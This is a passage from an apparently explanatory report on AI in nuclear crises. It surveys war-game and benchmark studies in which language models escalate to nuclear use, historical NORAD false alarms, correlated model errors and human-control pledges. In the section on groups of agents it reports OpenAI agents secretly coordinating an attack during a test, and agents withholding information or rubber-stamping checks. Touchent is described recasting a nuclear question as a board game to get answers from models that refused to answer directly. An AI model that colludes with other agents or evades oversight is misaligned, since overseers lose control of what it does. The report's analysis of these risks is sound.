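GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games, and in both an accident turned a less severe action it had chosen into all-out war. Some of the study's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but the main text and the appendix correct this. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. Accidents may have raised some of the other figures too. The "tactical use" column counts every action that scores 450 or more, including two that are threats against cities rather than strikes. The 95 per cent may therefore overstate how many games included a deliberate nuclear strike.

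Press reports added to the confusion. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 per cent and strategic threats at about half. Those numbers are close to the averages of the three models' rates (76 and 43 per cent), so they may not be shares of games. The software caused an accident in 86 per cent of games, but Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* gave that figure as the share of simulations in which the models went further than their own reasoning supported.

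In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another, and the second figure is based on only 28 cases.

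### Did deadlines cause the escalation?

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in all eight of its deadline games, but in only one open-ended game. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight deadline games. Claude Sonnet 4 usually escalated as far as threatening cities, with or without a deadline.

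Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained under one time frame and become dangerously aggressive under another. The deadlines may explain the difference, but the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must be considered", which comes close to inviting a nuclear strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario because nobody enforced the deadline. This would suggest that the deadline itself affected the model's behavior, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

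### What the models wrote about their reasons

The three models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it wrote that its planned strikes would avoid population centres, but an accident then turned them into all-out war.

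Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened cities but never chose to attack them. It wrote that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". It began the first-strike scenario against Gemini 3 Flash cautiously, noting that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a false report could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and it did switch between restraint and extreme escalation.

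These explanations don't necessarily show what caused the choices. Payne had the models write their assessment and forecast before choosing, so the choice couldn't shape those texts, but each model wrote its final justification in the same response as its decision. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 accurately described its worsening position and still held back, so a reader of its analysis could easily have predicted the wrong move.

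### Single questions about nuclear policy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of games. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models. The models often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

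CSIS then built a test about nuclear policy with the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 76 scenarios about escalation, each applicable to different nuclear-armed countries. The model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times. Four came from American developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 4.5-300B).

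Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of ERNIE 4.5's answers and 23 per cent of GLM-4.7's.

The models' advice varied widely by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In 2025, by contrast, the models gave the United States more escalatory advice than they gave China or Russia, but both the models and the questions had changed. The differences between countries don't prove bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a well-informed adviser might treat it differently.

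Showing restraint in a crisis did not mean a model would cooperate on other nuclear questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### How far do the answers change with the wording?

A model's recommendations can vary even when the wording of a question stays the same. In the CSIS test, a model's five answers to an identical escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For about a quarter of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Developers can reduce this randomness, but that only makes the answers more repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use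 most often, at 1.9 per cent.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. When Jensen and colleagues told models that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

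*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the largest effects. Touchent gave nine models the final move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without launching. The table shows how often the models launched anyway, in 30 runs per language.

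| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% |

Using Japanese made some models more restrained, but using other languages could make models less restrained. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every French and Portuguese run of this version.

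Touchent then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in a particular language. With an English prompt, the model launched in 40 per cent of runs when given no such instruction, 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent when told to reason in English. The rise from 40 to 93 per cent is more worrying than the difference between languages, because an official might well ask for careful analysis in English without expecting this to affect the recommendation.

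### Why do the models escalate?

The models may have refused to concede because the rules of the games made that a reasonable choice. In Payne's game, a player that made a concession while its opponent kept pressing would lose territory, and avoiding a war earned nothing. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The models did not see the scores, but they saw how territory had shifted after each turn.

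In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war and staged no demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

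That result suggests the objective matters a great deal. League and Dawson interpret it cautiously, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. They don't know whether their first two versions stayed peaceful because of the missing goals or the missing menu.

GPT-5.2's results in three of the studies provide indirect evidence that a model's objective affects its use of nuclear weapons. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, in which launching guaranteed victory. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, where escalation gained territory. In the CSIS test, which had no score to win, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The studies also differed in length, settings and what they counted, so the differences in results cannot be attributed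 to the objective alone. But a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons would not produce such different results.

Role-play may also contribute. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini 3 Flash's remarks about its useful unpredictability echo that description, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played Beta. Payne replies that each model kept its own habits whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how they would behave without the dramatic character descriptions, because all 21 games used the same two leaders.

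Other researchers blame the models' training text. Rivera and colleagues suggested that writing on international relations covers escalation more than de-escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, quoted by League and Dawson, similarly point to a training corpus heavy with coercion and deterrence theory. Touchent's results fit the broader idea that training text affects how models respond. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims, which may be why some models wrote about moral consequences when they reasoned in Japanese.

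None of these studies directly tested whether escalation-heavy training text makes models escalate. Doing so would require training two otherwise identical models on different collections of text, and outside researchers cannot even inspect the leading models' training data. Such text also can't be the full explanation if the same kind of model stays peaceful until someone gives it an objective. Both the text and the objective could still contribute, since a model could learn from strategic writing how to win a crisis by escalating, and do so mainly when someone tells it to win.

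Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training, may restrain models. In this common method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The closest thing to a test is Rivera and colleagues' comparison, in which the base version of GPT-4, without this training, was more violent than the version with it. Payne suspects that the same training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in his open-ended games, but he says he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the restraint is fragile, because the same model launched readily in Touchent's game.

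### Launch decisions and advice

One objection to these studies is that no government plans to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes otherwise. His 95 per cent figure describes three models in a game with particular rules, not the chance that a real crisis would become nuclear, and developers have since released newer models.

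The lack of a human comparison is also a serious weakness. Payne contrasts his models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. But those leaders knew that millions of people could die, whereas his models were playing a game. A fairer comparison would have people play the same game. They might escalate a lot too, since war games push human players towards action, as League and Dawson point out. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that a useful comparison would need a wide range of experts.

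In Touchent's study, several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. He got answers this way, but a model's choice in a board game may be weak evidence of what it would recommend to a defence ministry.

These objections are much weaker for AI that gives advice. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war through their effect on human leaders, for instance by reinforcing their blind spots or overwhelming them with information. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's behavior also changed most under a short deadline.

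An official who uses a model to draft options risks getting advice that depends on chance or on unintended effects of the request's wording. A request for options that would resolve a dispute "on our terms" could produce more nuclear threats than a request for ways to end the crisis. Adding a sentence about national survival could have the same effect, as could asking again. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and something milder in the other four. An official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing the threat. If two officials each ask the model the same question once, there is about a one-in-three chance that only one of them will see it.

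## What happens when several AI systems feed one another?

Officers in a warning centre would seldom depend on a single AI system. One program might identify vehicles in satellite images, another might look for unusual movements among them, and a third might summarise the results for a leader. Even if each program passed its own tests, the combination could fail. One program's mistake can carry over into the next, information about how certain a result is can get lost, or the same evidence can be counted twice. Two programs meant to check each other can make the same mistake. One system's output can also change what a second system observes and then return to the first as new input, so that a small disturbance grows.

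### Normal accidents

In discussing such interactions, McDonnell and colleagues cite the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling leaves operators little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

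His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They could have dealt with any one of these problems, but the combination misled them.

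Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba as an extra safeguard. Days later, on 28 October 1962, its operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported a missile heading for Florida, and officers learned the report was false only when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

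Other researchers thought well-run organisations could prevent most such accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle dangerous, complicated work with very few disasters. They attributed this record to constant training, duplicate equipment and people, leaders who put safety first, and rules that let junior staff stop an operation. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

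Both groups accept that parts will fail. They disagree about whether an organisation can learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. Sagan doubted it for nuclear forces, because secrecy and the fear of blame discourage people from reporting mistakes. A carrier crew also lands real aircraft every day, whereas a warning crew has never handled a real nuclear attack. But Perrow's theory is hard to test. It predicts that accidents will happen but not when, so decades of safety don't refute it. People are also more likely to call a system complex after it has failed.

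### The simulated attack of November 1979

In 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) was testing new software on the same computers that processed real warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

On 9 November, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how the attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre. All four centres were showing the same simulated data, which could easily have looked like four confirmations. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft.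 At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

The warning satellites and radars exposed the error because they reported no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says that NORAD officials took only three minutes to recognise and correct the mistake.

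In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) wrote that four months of tests and analysis had not reproduced the exact failure. He did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million.

### The failed chip of June 1980

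NORAD constantly sent messages to the other three command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Hart and Goldwater report that at about 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still had the bomber crews start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. The display then showed intercontinental missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

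NORAD's officers could not see the false numbers because they had no display of what their equipment was sending out. The other command posts had a second source of information, because the warning satellites and a radar that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD's computers. The displays of this direct data were empty. The numbers in NORAD's messages also followed no sensible pattern, and the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon were seeing different attacks. These disagreements helped to expose the 1980 attack as false. In 1979, a false attack had been more convincing because the screens agreed.

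The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no attack. But under the standard procedure, the conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. These human procedures were tightly coupled, since a call meant to calm the situation automatically led to another military precaution.

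Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, although the engineers who analysed the failures concluded that it was the cause.

During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone at about three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive, following the memoirs of former defense secretary Robert Gates, dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

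### Could better management have prevented the alarms?

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable and resulted from faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display of everything it sent. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. This comparison loosened the coupling between warning and response.

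The reforms support high-reliability theory, but they came only after the alarms. According to the Archive's summary, Sagan objected that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and overlooked deeper faults in the system's design. He also thought the same errors could have had worse results during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The system was complex, with 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions by GAO's count, and eight contractors working under four Air Force offices had developed it.

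Later evidence partly supports both sides. A few years after the alarms, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported to Congress that false events had continued despite the corrections. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the failures after 1980 did not lead to alert measures. Perrow may therefore have been right that errors would keep occurring, but better procedures may have stopped them from spreading as far.

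### Errors passed along a chain

Suppose a warning to a leader depends on five programs in a row, each of which is right 99 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are right is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951, or about 95 per cent.

About one result in twenty therefore contains an error somewhere. With twenty programs, all would be right only about 82 per cent of the time. The final answer could be wrong less often than errors occur, because a later program may correct an earlier mistake or the mistake may not matter.

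It can also be much higher if a later program looks for results that happen to be wrong. This could happen in McDonnell and colleagues' example, where one program draws a faulty map of enemy air defences and another uses it to plan a bomber's route. The result could be nuclear mission failure.

The route planner could make a small error rate much worse because it searches for the safest path. Suppose twenty corridors lead to the target and the enemy defends all of them. The first program wrongly marks each corridor as clear 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one corridor is marked clear is then 64 per cent, and the planner will choose such a corridor even though its own calculations are correct. A planner that picked a corridor at random would choose a wrongly marked one only 5 per cent of the time.

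McDonnell and colleagues also describe a setup that could lead to unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state uses AI to keep its nuclear command working after an attack on its leaders. One program gives launch authority to the most senior surviving official who can still communicate with the forces. A second program sends launch orders automatically. If the first program malfunctions, an unauthorised order could reach the forces, and people would have little time to stop it.

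The first program could wrongly transfer authority even without malfunctioning, because it can detect only whether someone answers, not whether they are alive. If jamming cut off an unhurt president, the program could transfer authority to a general, and the second program would accept the general's order because it relied on the first program's record. In this version, a person still has to give the order. An officer could confirm the transfer over a separate communications link, but that would use up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

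### How confidence gets lost or inflated

In the third of these chains, software that tracks the movements of an adversary's nuclear forces treats a routine fluctuation as very important. It sends an alert to another program, which combines information from many sources into a strategic warning, and a leader uses nuclear weapons in response to that warning.

A warning can seem more certain than it should when one program doesn't pass on the uncertainty in its output. Suppose the first program estimates a 60 per cent chance that some vehicles leaving a base are missile launchers, but passes on only the label "launchers". The second program estimates that if they are launchers, there is a 70 per cent chance that they are dispersing for war rather than for an exercise. The leader reads "70 per cent", but the chance that the vehicles are launchers dispersing for war is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent.

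Repeating evidence can have a larger effect. A satellite picture that is five times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times would raise the estimated chance of attack from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. If a movement detector, an intelligence summary and a news monitor all draw on this picture, and the combining program treats their three reports as separate evidence, it will put the chance at about 56 per cent. The KGB's watch list had the same weakness, but the repetition can be harder to notice in software because each report may describe the picture in different words.

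The opposite error could cause a missed attack. Suppose each program reports only if it puts the chance of attack above 50 per cent. Two programs find independent signs, each twelve times as likely before an attack as at other times. From a starting chance of 1 in 100, each sign alone raises the chance to 11 per cent, so neither program reports it. Together the signs would have raised it to 59 per cent.

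Developers can reduce these problems by passing on probabilities instead of labels, along with a record of where each piece of evidence came from. In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit requested confidence scores on alerts that can go directly to other machines. Those scores would correct the first error, but a program would also need the record of sources to detect that three reports are based on the same picture.

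### When two checks make the same mistake

In the earlier example, a second check ruled out 99 per cent of false alarms. This raised the chance that a remaining alarm was real from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, assuming the second check's errors were independent of the first system's.

Suppose instead that 30 per cent of false alarms have a cause that fools both systems, such as an unusual reflection of sunlight. Of the 0.1 false alarms a year, 0.03 now pass the check for this reason, and another 0.0007 pass by chance. There are still about 0.00098 real alarms a year. The chance that a surviving alarm is real is therefore

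0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.0307) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 per cent.

Even if only 1 per cent of false alarms fooled both systems, the figure would drop from a half to about a third. Adding a third system with the same weakness as the first two would leave it at about 3 per cent, whereas a third independent check would raise it to 99 per cent. An officer who saw three systems agree could not tell from the screens whether the third was independent or shared the others' weakness.

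Published measurements of such shared mistakes come mainly from language models, not warning systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

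Some of this agreement may be an artefact. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, and this will happen most often with the best models. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, but those are the errors a second check has to catch. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

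Majority votes have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

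Forecasting is closer to strategic warning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and the same correlation r between every pair, their average is as accurate as that of

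n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand such models would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

A high correlation between forecast errors doesn't prove that the models share a defect. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 60 per cent chance would make identical "errors" whichever way it turned out, because neither could know the outcome. But whatever the reason for the correlation, a leader who wants a second opinion would get almost no new information from the second forecast.

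The pattern is similar for images and numerical estimates. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about pictures had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after correcting for a few extreme questions. Asking the same model repeatedly averaged out its random errors but not the errors it made every time.

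Mixing models from different developers helps somewhat. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Panels with less correlated errors gained more from voting. But on panels of equally strong leading models, the effect of diversity on accuracy nearly disappeared, ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6 points.

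For nuclear warning, a different sensor is likely to be a better check than a different model. Even two models with independent errors would have reported the simulated attack of 1979 if both had received the simulated data. The satellites and radars exposed the error because their data had not passed through the contaminated computer. Differences in how computers process and display warning information can reveal a fault, as in June 1980, but they can also cause disagreement when time is short. GAO found such differences in 1986 among the computers at the four main command centres, according to a summary by The IT Law Wiki.

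### The stock-market crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The crash is one of the best-documented cases of automated systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

Prices were already falling because of bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 stock-market futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates futures, described how traders spread the disruption from the futures market to others within minutes. He stressed that there was no single culprit.

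The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The official investigation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found that high-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

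A simplified calculation shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to five trades in the next minute, as other programs pass it around. The program then sells 0.09 × 5, or 0.45, extra contracts for each one it sold before, and the effect dies out. If each contract leads to twelve trades, the program sells 1.08 extra contracts for each earlier one, and its sales keep growing. The threshold is about eleven trades per contract. A test in calm trading would not reveal the problem, because the same program would behave well under those conditions.

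The futures exchange's software eventually stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Rival militaries have no common exchange that could pause them both. Nor can they cancel a strike afterwards, the way the stock exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Falling prices also attract buyers in the end, who push them back up, but there is no similar correction for rising alert levels.

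Another reason the comparison exaggerates the danger is that the trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, while nuclear forces still need a person's order. A military also usually learns of an opponent's preparations much more slowly than a trader learns of a price. The crash is therefore better evidence about automated alerts, cyber defences or conventional weapons than about nuclear launch.

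### Feedback between rival forces

After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official could not rule it out, but said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do", according to the National Security Archive.

When two sides react to each other's moves, the disturbance fades if each response is smaller than the move before it and grows if each is larger. Ten responses, each half as large as the last move, reduce the disturbance to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten that are each 20 per cent larger make it about six times as large. Automation might not change the size of each response, but it could cut the time for ten exchanges from days to minutes, leaving diplomats less time to find out that the first move was a mistake.

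*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which people played rival forces equipped with autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is risky because a side that lets its weapons react automatically gives up time in which it could correct a mistake.

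The game can't show how often this would happen. The players and organisers had to imagine how future machines would behave, and a different scenario might have ended peacefully. Wong and colleagues recommended further games at the operational and strategic levels. They also suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems accidentally attacked friendly forces or civilians, which would at least provide evidence from real equipment.

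### Groups of AI agents

In the chains described so far, engineers decide which program feeds which. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software and often exchanging messages with other agents. Its connections are less predictable because it can choose what to consult and what to pass on.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined records of teams of language-model agents working on tasks such as programming. It identified 14 recurring kinds of failure, including agents ignoring what another agent had told them, withholding information that others needed, and approving results without checking them properly. Adding an agent to check the others' work therefore doesn't guarantee a proper check. Some of the failures came from badly designed instructions, which developers can improve.

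Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work separately in a July cybersecurity test had exchanged messages and coordinated an attack on another company.

An engineer can list the connections in a fixed chain of systems and test what happens when each one carries a false message. With agents, such a list may leave out connections they find for themselves. If a planning agent and a warning agent can both use a shared folder, the planner's hypothetical attack could end up in the warning agent's evidence, much as simulated data entered the live display in 1979. Running the two agents on separate, unlinked computers would be a stronger safeguard than telling them not to communicate.

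## Would a human check catch the error?

Governments usually respond to worries about AI in nuclear operations by promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does much less to protect a leader from making the decision on the basis of a false warning.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves Israel and North Korea as the only two of the nine nuclear-armed states without one. The wording varies, and only some of the statements mention the information a leader receives.

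| Who and when | What people will control | Is information mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible | No |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
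| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field | No |
| US, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |

The word "informing" makes the first and last of these promises broader than the one China joined, but no state has explained what human involvement in informing a decision requires. An officer who reads an AI-written summary and passes it to the president is involved in informing the decision, even if the officer cannot tell whether the summary is wrong.

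US law is narrower on this point. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. If a president ordered a strike because of a false alarm, officers would satisfy that principle by carrying out the order by hand.

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" also concerns the action, requiring an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop what the machine has begun. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it. The objection may be convenient for Russia, but the Arms Control Association also notes that states haven't agreed on any definitions.

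The gap matters because militaries are applying AI to the information first. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he considered its spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to his command's mission and helped it analyse large streams of data.

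### What a reviewer needs

To catch a machine's error, a reviewer needs time to examine the result and an independent source to compare it with. The reviewer must also know how the system tends to fail and have the authority to disagree without first proving the software wrong. Shanahan adds that the reviewer must first know that AI was involved. A leader may not realise that software shaped an intelligence assessment, and in a crisis there may be no time to ask.

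Without these conditions, a human check can increase the number of errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 assessments and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the errors but also wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct assessments, or 198 of them. Total errors rise from 100 to 218. If a second sensor helped the reviewer cut wrongful corrections to 0.1 per cent of the correct assessments, the total would be only about 30. The first reviewer might still be worth having if the 80 errors caught were false attack warnings and the 198 new ones were harmless.

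The example also shows why people stop checking. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the careful reviewer in the first case, and each day's results would seem to confirm that the software deserves trust. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject such advice even when it is good.

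Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first choice, they could change it in response to advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters varied how thoroughly they described the adviser as having been tested.

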